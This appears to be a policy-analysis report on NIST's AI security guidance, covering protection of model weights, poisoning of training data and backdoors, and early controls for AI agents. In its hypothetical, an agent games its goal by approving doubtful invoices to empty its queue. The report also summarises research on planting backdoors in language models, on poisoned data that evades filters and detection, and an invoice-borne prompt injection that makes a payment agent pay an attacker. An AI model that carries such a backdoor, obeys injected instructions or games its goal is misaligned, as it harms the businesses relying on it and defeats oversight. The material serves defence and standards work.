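NIST discussed the draft at a workshop on 14 January 2026. Its summary report, as described by NIST, covers governance, the new ways in which attackers can reach AI systems, the need for consistent terms, and requests for use cases. NIST's blog post on the event gives more detail:

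- more examples about AI agents, which may need special treatment in all three focus areas;
- use cases and illustrations, such as the security of computers that control machinery;
- a workbook that readers can filter, and a version that software can read;
- help with testing AI systems, which many participants found difficult;
- AI bills of materials, which list the components of an AI system;
- no guidelines so specific that they would soon be out of date.

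The last request conflicts with several of the others, because an example about today's agents will help readers this year but may seem outdated in three years. NIST could publish the examples separately and replace them often without changing the outcomes and general notes, though it did not announce such a plan in the post.

Participants also described new committees and chief AI officers, but had not settled who should be accountable for the results. They generally agreed that people should continue to oversee AI used for security.

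The written comments were more technical. According to its overview slides, NIST received 144 submissions averaging about ten comments each, and over half of the comments concern the notes for particular subcategories. That is encouraging for NIST, because people who correct individual notes have mostly accepted the profile's structure.

In the April and May sessions, NIST asked for reactions to its proposed changes. The session on 5 May covered agents and "zero trust", an approach in which a system trusts no user, device, model or agent by default and keeps checking identities and permissions. Commenters wanted more on zero trust. In its paper for the session, NIST considered leaving the subject to its other publications or adding a short section, but preferred to add notes to selected subcategories.

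The 12 May agenda in NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) covered the roles of different readers, the supply chain, AI bills of materials and formats for the profile. The draft already recommends a bill of materials in the general notes for GV.SC-02, but that row has a priority of 3 in every focus area. The hospital could use a bill of materials to check whether its scheduling tool contains a component with a newly discovered flaw, provided the vendor keeps the list up to date.

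The session papers contain proposals, and NIST has not yet published a draft that shows which ones it adopted. It had planned to release the next version, the initial public draft, in 2026. The roadmap in its overview slides also includes a third workshop and possibly a second public draft before the final version. On 3 August 2026, NIST published its summaries of both workshops. Megas, Patrick and Snyder's *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1* (2026) came out 16 months after the workshop it describes.

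After the project became the Cyber SI Profile, NIST's project page still offered only the preliminary draft. Megas and colleagues warn in the draft that significant changes are possible. A hospital can already use the notes as a list of questions for its vendor. The next draft may not include priorities, however, so the hospital should be more careful about building a budget around them.

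## Protecting model weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use stolen weights, a thief needs only the model's architecture (the structure of its calculations), which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model. The developer's filters and monitoring no longer apply to the stolen copy.

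NIST treats model weights like other sensitive files, which organisations can protect with controls they already know. Supporters of fixed protection levels think the usual baselines are too weak for the models that foreign governments most want to steal. NIST's view is easy to accept for most models. For example, a factory can retrain its maintenance model at modest cost, and few spies would want it. The disagreement is mainly about the handful of developers with the most capable models.

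### NIST's recommendations

Two high-priority tasks in SP 800-218A deal with model weights. Under PS.1.1, which covers storing code securely, NIST recommends allowing only indirect access to the weights. A researcher with indirect access can ask a service to run or fine-tune the model and return the result, but can't open or copy the weights file. A thief who steals the researcher's password gets only the same limited access. NIST also asks developers to consider preventing all human access to weights, which would require them to automate installing and repairing the service.

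NIST recommends in PS.1.3 that developers keep weights apart from training data, restrict access to them during development and monitor them continuously. It also recommends further measures in proportion to the risk, such as encryption, hashes, digital signatures, multi-party authorisation and air gaps, which keep a computer disconnected from outside networks.

| Measure | What it stops | What can get past it |
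|---|---|---|
| Separation from training data | A thief who breaks into one store and gets both | A thief who wants only the weights |
| Monitoring | Thefts that are slow or unusual enough for someone to notice | A theft that looks like normal work |
| Encryption | A thief who takes a disk or a backup | Anyone who controls the program that decrypts the weights |
| Hashes and signatures | Someone who secretly alters or replaces the file | Copying, because the original stays the same |
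| Multi-party authorisation | One person, or one stolen account, acting alone | Two people who work together |
| Air gap | Most attacks over the internet | People who can reach the machines or carry devices to them |

NIST does not specify how much risk justifies an air gap. One developer could disconnect its most capable model from the internet while another only encrypts a similar one, and both could call their choice proportionate to the risk.

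Secrecy can also matter for a cheap model if its developer trained it on private data, because the model may reveal some of that data. In PS.3.2, NIST recommends that developers track models trained on medical records, card numbers and similar data, then decide whether to limit access to people already allowed to see the data.

For deployed models, the January 2026 overlay outline includes SC-07(10), a control outside the moderate baseline. It requires an organisation to prevent exfiltration (the unauthorised removal of information) and to test for it at intervals the organisation chooses.

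In the outline, NIST applies SC-07(10), the control for preventing exfiltration, only to deployment and maintenance. It assumes that exfiltration may do less harm during training, when ordinary IT methods may be able to prevent it. Most of the advice is about what attackers can learn by using the finished model, such as details of the training data. NIST does not mention weights by name. It suggests testing more or less often depending on how sensitive the data are and how critical the system is, but gives no interval.

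These assumptions suit a factory's maintenance model better than a frontier model. Someone who steals a frontier model late in training may get most of the finished product before its developer releases it. The planned overlay for AI developers may still address this risk.

### Weights in use

A company can't keep the weights of a commercial chatbot offline, because its servers use them to compute every answer. During inference (running a trained model), servers decrypt the weights and load them into the memory of AI accelerators, the specialised chips that do the calculations. A popular service keeps copies on many machines, and customers' queries have to reach those machines over the internet. RAND notes that this need for constant availability limits how far a developer can isolate a model.

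Disk encryption does not protect weights that a server has already decrypted. Confidential computing is meant to help by having the processor decrypt data only inside a protected area, which an attacker who controls the rest of the server can't read. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was an important next step, although it was not ready for production in mid-2024.

The technology still had gaps in March 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) points out that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depends on the server's main processor, and that commercial designs are not intended to resist physical attacks on the hardware.

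The size of the weights makes them easier to protect. RAND estimates that frontier models take up terabytes of storage, while a chatbot's answers are short text, so a developer can limit how much data leaves the machines that hold the weights.

The time needed to steal model weights over a network is the file's size divided by the connection's speed. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so copying it at one gigabit per second takes a little over two hours. If hardware limits all outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, copying it takes about 93 days. That connection can still carry roughly 20,000 words a second, enough for a research team. The limit slows a theft even if nobody has noticed it, which monitoring cannot do.

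The limit is weaker for a large commercial service. If the service needs 100 times as much capacity to send its answers, a thief who used all of that capacity could copy the terabyte in less than a day. Thieves can also compress the weights or send different parts from different sites. Some of RAND's experts considered output limits extremely useful and cheap in practice, while others thought they would not work and would severely disrupt legitimate use.

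### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It listed 38 attack vectors, or ways an attacker could get closer to a model's weights. They range from guessing passwords to bribing employees and seizing a site by military force. Some are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a computer.

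RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and skill. For each class, the experts estimated the feasibility of each attack vector on a scale from 1 to 5. RAND then generally placed each defence at the lowest security level (SL) where the attacker scored above 1 for the attack that the defence addresses. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should resist | Some of the added measures | Example of an existing standard included |
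|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Access control, access logs | Lowest stage of CISA's Zero Trust Maturity Model |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers, encryption when moving them | NIST's SSDF |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access through software that makes copying hard, multi-party authorisation | NIST's SP 800-171 |
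| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing | FedRAMP High |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone | Protection equal to that for top secret information |

The Zero Trust Maturity Model, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes stages in adopting zero trust. RAND asks for a higher stage at each level up to SL4. SP 800-171 is NIST's set of requirements for organisations that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. FedRAMP High is the strictest level of the FedRAMP cloud programme and is based on the high baseline of SP 800-53.

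RAND therefore uses NIST's work but doesn't consider any of these standards enough by itself. SL2 includes following the SSDF as one item among dozens, and that level does not try to stop insiders. A cloud service that met FedRAMP High would still lack the hardware output limits and four independent layers of security that RAND includes in SL4. RAND's analysis is the clearest expert support for the view that ordinary baselines can't protect the most valuable weights.

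RAND's security levels (SLs) still rest on expert opinion, which is weakest on the higher levels, where disagreement matters most. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. It describes its levels as a guide for security teams, not a complete standard, and does not specify which models need which level.

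RAND has since applied the same approach to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI models better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) defines five separate levels for these insights and renames the 2024 levels WSL1 to WSL5, for "weight security level". A company that thinks attackers are more interested in its weights than its insights might aim for WSL4 for the weights but only the second level for the insights.

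The new report gives NIST's comparison some support. Among a developer's secrets, weights are relatively easy to treat as a file because the developer can keep them on a few guarded servers, whereas an employee can give away an insight in conversation. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that stolen weights can reveal some of the insights behind them, so the developer may lose more than the model itself.

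### An overlay for the highest level

Thiergart and colleagues have turned part of SL5 into an SP 800-53 overlay. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI developers to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. The overlay is a draft (version 0.1) and covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and hardware. They assume attackers who could spend up to $1 billion and employ the equivalent of 1,000 experts for years.

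Under the draft, developers keep the weights in "weight enclaves", groups of machines inside a larger network with no outside connections. Each enclave is at a single site and runs only software that the developer has tested and signed. Researchers do most of their work outside the enclaves and send requests to the model inside.

For SC-07(10), Thiergart and colleagues add a hardware limit on the data that can leave an enclave, meant to be low enough that stealing the weights would take too long to be practical even if other defences fail. A team that needs to move more data must carry it on encrypted physical media. To save capacity, the developer can remove the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave.

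NIST and the task force use the same control for different purposes. NIST's outline uses it mainly to address what users can extract from a predictive model, while the SL5 draft uses it to put a physical limit on the speed of a theft. The catalogue's wording allows both uses because it requires organisations to prevent exfiltration without prescribing a method.

Thiergart and colleagues fill in some of the blanks in NIST's control statements but otherwise leave them unchanged, and put most of their requirements in supplemental guidance. Even at SL5, they let the developer set the output limit and the frequency of exfiltration tests. SP 800-53 did not cover everything they wanted. It has no direct equivalent to the draft's separate section on constructing secure facilities, and the draft's control on keeping a supplier inventory comes from another NIST publication, SP 800-161.

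The catalogue thus provides much of the protection needed, even against the most capable attackers. But Thiergart and colleagues achieve much of this protection by giving up features that commercial developers want. Their network has no publicly accessible components, so a company could not serve ordinary customers from it. They designed it mainly for developers that use AI to automate their own research. They leave open whether the design would also rule out training one model across distant sites.

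### An insider with access to the cluster

An engineer with an account on an AI developer's cluster, the linked computers that train and run its models, doesn't need to break in to steal the weights. Her employer can't simply remove her access, because she needs it to do her job.

Under NIST's guidance, whether an employee could steal the model weights depends on which measures the developer has adopted. Least privilege (AC-06) allows her the access her work requires, and encryption does not stop her if the cluster decrypts the weights for her programs. If she has only indirect access, she can't open the file, but she might hide code in a training program to copy the weights while it runs. Multi-party authorisation would require her to get a colleague's approval, and under SC-07(10) the developer might detect or block the transfer.

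NIST names several measures that could stop an insider from stealing model weights, but a developer can decide that some of them cost too much and still claim to follow SP 800-218A. The 59 controls proposed for the predictive AI overlay include none from the personnel security family, which covers staff screening, or the programme management family, which covers insider threat programmes. NIST wrote that list for organisations using predictive models and calls it incomplete, so it may still include these controls for AI developers.

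RAND's measures for security level 2 (SL2) are not designed to stop an engineer from stealing the weights, and RAND warns that insiders are among the biggest risks at that level. At SL3, engineers can reach the weights only through a simple interface that makes copying difficult, and sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. The developer also runs an insider threat programme and has testers pose as dishonest employees. At SL4, hardware limits how fast data can leave the system.

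Under the SL5 draft, the AI developer has to test and sign an engineer's program before it can run in an enclave, and the engineer can't type commands there interactively. AC-03(2), the SP 800-53 control on dual authorisation, requires two people to approve actions the developer designates. Thiergart and colleagues want one of the two approvers for any operation on weights to be a specially vetted custodian. Two authorised people must be present in the secure area at all times. An engineer trying to steal the weights would probably need an accomplice, and the output limit would still slow them both down.

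These controls depend on the developer choosing trustworthy custodians. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet staff thoroughly enough to counter a foreign state, and suggest that companies may need the government's help. The controls also slow down honest engineers who can't debug code alongside the weights. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with authorised access to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or impractical.

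In this case, NIST is mostly right about the catalogue, which has controls for nearly every measure that would stop the engineer. Supporters of fixed levels are right about selection, because a developer can't claim SL3 or higher while leaving out that level's insider protections.

### What developers report, and known leaks

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger protections, called ASL-3, with its model Claude Opus 4. It described more than 100 security controls, including two-party authorisation for access to weights and rules that let employees' computers run only approved programs. It also limited outgoing data. Anthropic called these limits preliminary and expected to lower them until stealing the weights without detection would be very difficult.

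Anthropic's longer report on the measures describes them as protecting weights against non-state attackers. The company's policy at the time excluded sophisticated insiders and most attacks by states. Sophisticated insiders include employees who have or can request access to systems that process the weights, such as the engineer in the example. ASL-3 therefore excludes an attacker that RAND's SL3 is meant to stop, despite the similar names.

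Anthropic wrote in 2026 that implementing the ASL-3 standard had proved feasible. This is evidence that a commercial developer can limit outgoing data and require two-party authorisation without closing its service. It is weaker evidence of how well the measures work, because Anthropic is reporting on itself and a control that is in place may still fail to stop a capable thief.

In 2024, RAND counted one and arguably two cases in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing reports about models from Meta and Mistral. These leaks show that losing control of weights is a practical risk, but concluding that SP 800-53 is inadequate would require knowing which controls the companies had in place and how the weights leaked despite them.

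Public cases also understate the threat. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. A developer that knows of no theft may have good security or may have failed to detect one.

### Copying a model through its interface

An attacker can sometimes copy a model without stealing the file that contains its weights. In model extraction, the attacker sends the model many queries and uses the answers to reconstruct some or all of its weights, or a close equivalent. In distillation, the attacker trains a second model to imitate the answers. The second model has different weights and may be less capable, but it can still reproduce valuable skills that the attacker did not pay to develop.

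Encryption, air-gapped storage and guards do little against either attack, because the attacker may be a paying customer. Limiting outgoing data also doesn't help much with distillation, since the attacker wants the same text that other customers buy. NIST's outline rightly treats SC-07(10) as partly about how people use a deployed model, but it does not explain how to distinguish someone collecting answers to train a competing model from a company that asks many ordinary questions.

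RAND includes both attacks in its security levels. At SL3, it recommends limiting the number of queries from one set of credentials, which makes copying harder. An attacker can respond by opening more accounts, so the developer also has to look for accounts that seem to work together. RAND's experts generally agreed that the feasibility of such AI-specific attacks, and of many of the defences, was highly uncertain.

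Thiergart and colleagues count a protected model's outputs among the assets to defend, because others could use them for distillation. Their network serves no outside customers, so none can copy the model this way. A commercial developer can't do the same with a product it wants to sell. It lacks a technique for preventing this kind of copying, and neither a higher security level nor an extra control would supply one.

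### Open-weight models

A developer that publishes a model's weights no longer has a secret file to protect, so RAND excludes such models from its analysis. The developer has to decide carefully whether to publish, because it can't retrieve the copies if the model later turns out to be dangerous.

In PS.1.3 of SP 800-218A, NIST recommends monitoring the confidentiality of weights "for closed models only", but their integrity for all models. Integrity matters even when weights are public, because someone who replaces a popular model with an altered version on a download site could give thousands of organisations a model with a backdoor.

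The hashes and signatures that NIST recommends under PS.2.1 let users detect such a replacement, but only if the developer protects them too. An attacker who can change both the model and the hash posted beside it can make them match. A digital signature is safer because a forger needs the developer's secret signing key. For an open-weight developer, this key may need stronger protection than the weights.

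If a hospital fine-tunes an open model on patients' letters, the new weights may reveal private information, so the hospital can't treat them as public just because the original weights were. The developer of an open model also needs to keep its weights confidential before release if it wants to test the model and keep the option of not publishing it.

### Findings that would settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would come from controlled attempts at theft. An independent team could test a developer that has fully implemented the high baseline and NIST's recommendations for weights, including the optional measures. The developer would replace the weights with a dummy file of realistic size and give the testers an engineer's account. Another team could run the same test on a system built to RAND's SL3 or SL4. SL4 already includes automated and manual attempts to steal weights.

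If the testers repeatedly failed against NIST's measures, the case for a separate standard would be much weaker, at least for protection against insiders and criminals. If they succeeded because the developer had implemented a control badly, that would be little evidence against the catalogue. If they used a route that no control covers, that would show a gap in the catalogue. If they succeeded because the developer had skipped a measure that NIST leaves optional, that would support fixed levels without showing that the catalogue needs new controls.

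Such tests would provide less evidence about foreign intelligence services, because no testing team has their money, patience or secret tools. The best evidence about those attackers would be a detailed investigation of a real theft, covering which controls were in place and how the thief got around them.

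## Verifying training data

Unlike copying model weights, corrupting training data may not require getting into the developer's systems. An attacker can post a doctored page on the web and wait for a developer to download it. If the developer then records a hash of the page, later checks can prove only that the page has not changed since the hash was recorded, and it was already harmful by then.

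This is less of a problem with program code, because somebody usually wrote or reviewed the reference copy for later checks. Nobody has read most of the text in a large training set. Signing the data like code, as commenters on the Cyber AI Profile suggest, would expose later tampering but wouldn't show that the text was safe when it was signed.

### What NIST asks developers to do

SP 800-218A has four tasks on the data used to train, test, fine-tune and align a model. Aligning a model means adjusting it to behave as its developer wants.

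Under PS.1.2, a high-priority task, developers protect the data from unauthorised access and changes. NIST recommends continuously monitoring the integrity of all the data and the confidentiality of any that is not public. This protects against an intruder who edits a data set after the developer has collected it, but not against the doctored web page, because its author never touched the developer's systems.

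Under PW.3.1, also a high-priority task, developers analyse data for signs of poisoning, tampering, bias and homogeneity before using it. NIST lists methods such as anomaly detection, filtering and fact-checking, and suggests that people might also examine the data. It leaves the choice to the developer and does not specify the smallest amount of poisoned data the method should be able to detect.

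Under PW.3.2, a medium-priority task, developers should track where data came from, when known, and document which data have no known origin. NIST acknowledges that developers cannot always verify provenance because it "is not always known", but considers the records worth keeping.

Under PW.3.3, also medium priority, developers add adversarial samples to the training and testing data. These samples are made to mislead a model, so that it learns to resist them. NIST recommends testing them and restricting their use, which is sensible for deliberately hostile data. The main weakness is that the developer has to guess what an attacker will do. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) proposes a related technique, "defensive poisoning", and claims that it can neutralise a backdoor without knowing the trigger or the behaviour in advance. If the claim holds up, the technique would make PW.3.3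 much more useful.

NIST's proposed controls for the predictive AI overlay include SR-04 (provenance) and SI-10 (input validation). SR-04 has a blank in which an organisation names the systems, components and associated data it will track, so it could enter its training data there. SI-10 works well for obviously wrong input, such as a sensor reading of 9,000 degrees or a name in a date field, but a false repair record would pass if it had the right format and a plausible value.

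### How little poison an attacker needs

Researchers used to measure poisoned data as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that large models were fairly safe, because even 0.1% of a huge data set is a lot of text for one attacker to plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

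The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the values adjusted during training). Larger models received proportionally more clean data, but the number of poisoned documents was fixed at 100, 250 or 500 regardless of model size. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, to teach the model to write gibberish whenever it saw the phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

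The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, the word fragments developers use to measure text. That is 0.0035% of the training data for a standard 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

These shares can be used to calculate how likely a sampling check is to find poisoned data. If a fraction *p* of the documents is poisoned and someone reads *n* documents at random, the chance of seeing at least one poisoned document is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table assumes that clean documents are as long as the poisoned ones on average. If clean documents are shorter, there are more of them, and the chance of seeing a poisoned one is lower.

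| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
| Approximate number of documents | 7 million | 155 million |
| Poisoned share | 1 in 29,000 | 1 in 620,000 |
| Chance that a sample of 10,000 includes a poisoned document | 30% | 1.6% |
| Sample needed for a 95% chance | 86,000 | 1.9 million |

One person reading a document a minute would need about 15 years of full-time work to read 1.9 million documents, and would still have to recognise the poisoned one. The manual spot checks that NIST suggests under PW.3.1 are therefore nearly useless against this kind of attack on a large model.

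An automated filter can read every document. The poison it misses is a bigger problem than its false alarms, since a developer with 155 million documents can do without a million harmless ones. A filter that caught 60% of the 250 poisoned documents would leave 100, which was too few in these experiments. But an attacker who expected the filter could plant 2,500, and the filter would have to catch 96% of them to leave only 100.

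### Limits of the 2025 result

Few attackers would want a backdoor that only makes a model write gibberish after a rare phrase. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later stages that turn a raw model into a usable assistant. They also assumed that the attacker had already got the documents into the training data.

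Their smaller experiments suggest that the pattern extends beyond gibberish. They got similar results when they taught a model to switch from English to German, and when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. In the fine-tuning test, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. But the figure of 250 comes only from the gibberish experiments.

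A year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a much more dangerous behaviour, a backdoor that made an AI agent download and run an attacker's program. The researchers poisoned only the first stage of training, then put the models through three further stages with clean data.

The backdoor survived, and with 0.1% of the data poisoned, the largest agent issued the malicious command for 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was ordinary text in the user's request. When the trigger was a rare string planted in material that the agent read, it did so for 10.5%. Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries, so the rates for a single try are lower. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests of ability and almost never issued the command without the trigger, so a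 developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed the backdoor.

This attack needed far more poison than the gibberish one. A share of 0.1% meant about half a million documents. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that Souly and colleagues needed, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts. More complicated behaviour may therefore take much more poison, so the figure of 250 documents shouldn't be applied to every backdoor.

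The attack's effect on larger models is also unclear. Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, all smaller than the largest model from 2025. The attack became more effective as model size increased, and the researchers expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but they could not afford to test this.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend after fine-tuning. The poisoned data made models favour one company over a rival. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect after clean fine-tuning, while models about ten times larger kept less than 15%. The two experiments used different behaviours, measures and ranges of model size, so neither refutes the other. Together they show that neither result can be confidently extrapolated to a frontier model.

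### Detecting poisoned data

Many filters look for a group of samples that differs from the rest. *GradSentry* (2026), which proposes a new filter, points out that such comparisons need enough data and become unreliable when one group is much larger than the other. Poisoned samples are usually far fewer than clean ones.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that filters can miss every poisoned example even when poison is fairly common. The test dataset had 100 poisoned examples and 5,040 harmless ones, so almost 2% of it was poisoned. Most of the filter settings found none of the poisoned examples, which looked like ordinary examples for the task.

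In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave the defender even more help: one filter was a language model that had a full description of the attack. The poisoned examples look harmless but make a model favour a particular person, country or religion after fine-tuning. None of the main filters caught more than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same share as they wrongly flagged in clean data. The attack survived all 11 defences tested, including one in which another model rewrote every answer.

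The same filters caught every poisoned example in an older attack that used a conspicuous trigger word. PW.3.1 is worth carrying out because it can stop crude attacks, but a clean result doesn't prove that the data haven't been poisoned.

Unlike the attacks in the 2025 study, the attack in *Phantom Transfer* depended on the share of data that was poisoned, and in the main experiments the whole data set was poisoned. An attacker would probably have to supply a large part of the fine-tuning data. A developer that knows its suppliers has a reasonable chance of preventing this, so provenance records may help most against the attacks that filters are worst at stopping.

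### Finding a backdoor after training

A developer that can't find poisoned data can still look for a backdoor in the finished model, as NIST recommends under PW.7.2. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works on about 800 models, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, that the researchers fine-tuned to have backdoors. The defender could inspect the weights and knew what kind of bad behaviour to look for, but did not have the training data, the trigger or a clean model for comparison.

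Hughes and colleagues got the best results with a simple method. They took about 24,000 random tokens, added the real trigger to the list, tried each candidate on about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the bad behaviour appeared. This identified the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. More sophisticated methods, which search for a trigger by adjusting the prompt step by step, never found it and instead found general ways to get round the model's refusals.

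A real defender would not have the trigger on the list. If the trigger is a single token, the defender can still find it by trying the whole vocabulary. For a two-token phrase, the same 24,000 candidates give 576 million pairs, and testing each pair on 150 prompts would take about 86 billion queries. Some backdoors in the benchmark respond to a topic or writing style, so there may be no fixed string to find.

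Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably reveals every backdoor. They did find that some poisoned models became unusually easy to jailbreak in general, which is a useful warning sign. Most of their models had trained on data that was 10% poisoned, so it is uncertain how strong this sign would be after a subtler attack.

Questioning the model directly has similar limits. When Draganov and colleagues tried this, a judging model flagged a problem in every evaluation of a model with a simple planted preference, but also in 30% of evaluations of a clean model. The method did much worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger. A developer can therefore pass the retest under PW.8.2 with a backdoor still in place.

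### A factory's repair records and a developer's web text

Suppose a factory fine-tunes a model on 20,000 of its own repair records to predict which machines will fail. The factory knows where every record came from because technicians log in to write them. It can limit who edits the records (PS.1.2), keep the author and date of each one (PW.3.2 and SR-04), and reject entries from unknown accounts or in the wrong format (SI-10).

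Access controls don't stop a technician from entering false records, but the factory can compare a repair record with the order for the spare part and with sensor readings from before and after the repair. If she has falsified 200 records, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If she has falsified only 20, the factory would have to check about 2,800 for the same chance, which is tedious but feasible. Once it finds a false record, it can check everything else she entered.

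The controls work here much as NIST intended, but they cover only the factory's own records, not the data used to train any downloaded model the factory started from.

A developer that trains on web text can carry out the same tasks and get much less from them. It can store each page with its address, the date of collection and a hash. But the address identifies the site, and a stranger may have written part of the page. Graf and colleagues studied this route by simulating planted comments in stored copies of web pages, so as not to affect real sites:

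- 3.4% of 181,857 pages had a comment section that they could detect;
- 71.9% of the planted comments survived when software extracted the text;
- 5.5% of the extracted pages then survived the usual filters for length, language and quality.

Multiplying these figures gives a chance of about 0.13% that a comment aimed at a random page would reach the training data. An attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 poisoned documents, which is feasible with automated posting. The true chance may be lower, because some sites require an account and moderators delete comments. Even so, the provenance record for a poisoned page would be accurate and name a site that the developer had good reason to trust.

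The developer could close this route by discarding comments when it extracts the text, but it would lose some useful discussion. Graf and colleagues found that another route, advertisements, was already closed because the ads' main content did not reach the extracted text. The developer could also accept text only from sources it trusts, as in SI-10(05), but it would lose much of the web. It has no equivalent of the factory's spare-part orders to check the remaining text against. Hu and colleagues therefore consider checking an agent's actions the more practical defence.

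### Tracing the cause after an incident

Incomplete records are more useful once something has gone wrong. If users report that a model writes gibberish after a certain phrase, a developer that kept its training data can search for the phrase, find the documents that contain it and see which sites they came from and when. It can then remove other material from those sites and check which of its other models used the same data. NIST's note to RV.3.1 is about this kind of review.

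Provenance records are useful even when they have gaps. If the developer knows the source of 95% of its data, it can examine the other 5% first, or at least tell customers which part of the search is incomplete. This is a good reason to document unknown provenance under PW.3.2, even though the record can't prevent an attack.

The search works only if somebody notices the backdoor and works out the trigger. It would not help much with *Phantom Transfer*, in which no suspicious phrase appears in the data. Finding the poisoned documents also doesn't repair the model. Souly and colleagues saw one backdoor fade slowly during further training on clean data, but the agents that Hu and colleagues trained kept theirs through three clean training stages. The developer may have to retrain the model or return to a version saved before it was trained on the poisoned data.

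NIST's advice on keeping training data is weaker than it should be. Under PS.1.2, developers need only consider storing the data for future reference, if feasible. Storage is expensive for large developers, and privacy or copyright law may require them to delete some material. But without the data, an investigator has only a list of addresses whose pages may have changed or disappeared. Hughes and colleagues also warn that an attacker might delete the poisoned data after training. Hashes would help detect this, because removing or altering documents in the archive would cause a mismatch. NIST could recommend that developers keep their training data and record what they delete and why.

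## Controls for AI agents and injected instructions

An attacker who can't reach a model's training data can still give an AI agent instructions by writing something it will read. Suppose a wholesaler has an agent that reads the invoices in its accounts inbox, compares each one with the purchase order and pays it through the company's bank. A stranger sends an invoice containing instructions for the agent, which follows them and pays the stranger's account. This is called indirect prompt injection, and it doesn't require access to the AI system.

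SP 800-53 has controls for most of what the wholesaler should do about this, but some of them work much better for a clerk or an ordinary program than for an AI agent.

### NIST's plans for agents

The wholesaler's agent falls under the single-agent use case in IR 8605D, the planned overlay volume on agents. If one agent read the mail and passed instructions to another that made the payments, the multi-agent use case would apply. NIST has not drafted the overlay for either use case, so the wholesaler can't yet look up which controls NIST would choose.

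NIST has collected a lot of advice in the meantime. On 8 January 2026, the day it posted the outline of the predictive overlay, its centre for AI standards published NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). NIST set aside the risks that agents share with other software, such as flaws in login systems, and asked about three that come from the model inside the agent:

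- attacks through data that the model meets in training or in use, including indirect prompt injection;
- backdoors that someone has placed in the model on purpose;
- models that nobody has tampered with but whose behaviour still threatens security.

The last item is the least familiar to security staff. If the wholesaler's agent has learned to treat an empty inbox as success, it might approve doubtful invoices to clear the queue. Researchers call it specification gaming when a system meets its stated goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose. Because no intruder is involved, access controls can limit the damage but can't remove the cause.

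NIST also asked whether some existing security practices might be inappropriate for agents. It took answers until 9 March and published an overview of them in May. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among commenters that agents bring new threats, that these threats discourage organisations from using agents, and that the basic principles of cybersecurity remain relevant but need adapting.

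Most commenters wanted NIST to adapt its existing publications by adding overlays and profiles for agents to SP 800-53, CSF 2.0 and SP 800-218A, instead of creating a parallel framework. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review of the filings, calls this the most common position and lists Amazon, Microsoft and the research centre CSET among its supporters. Large technology companies have a commercial reason to prefer the existing framework, because they have already paid to comply with it.

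Mackoul (2026), in the Computing Community Consortium blog post *Assessing Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence*, calls agent security in many ways "fundamentally different" from earlier cybersecurity challenges. *Agent Security RFI*, from the think tank CNAS, treats secure inputs, monitoring and access control as old concerns, but notes that ordinary software executes predefined instructions while an agent interprets them.

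"Adapting" a control can mean adding a paragraph of advice or inventing a new technique. For the payment agent, which of these is needed varies by control.

### An identity of its own

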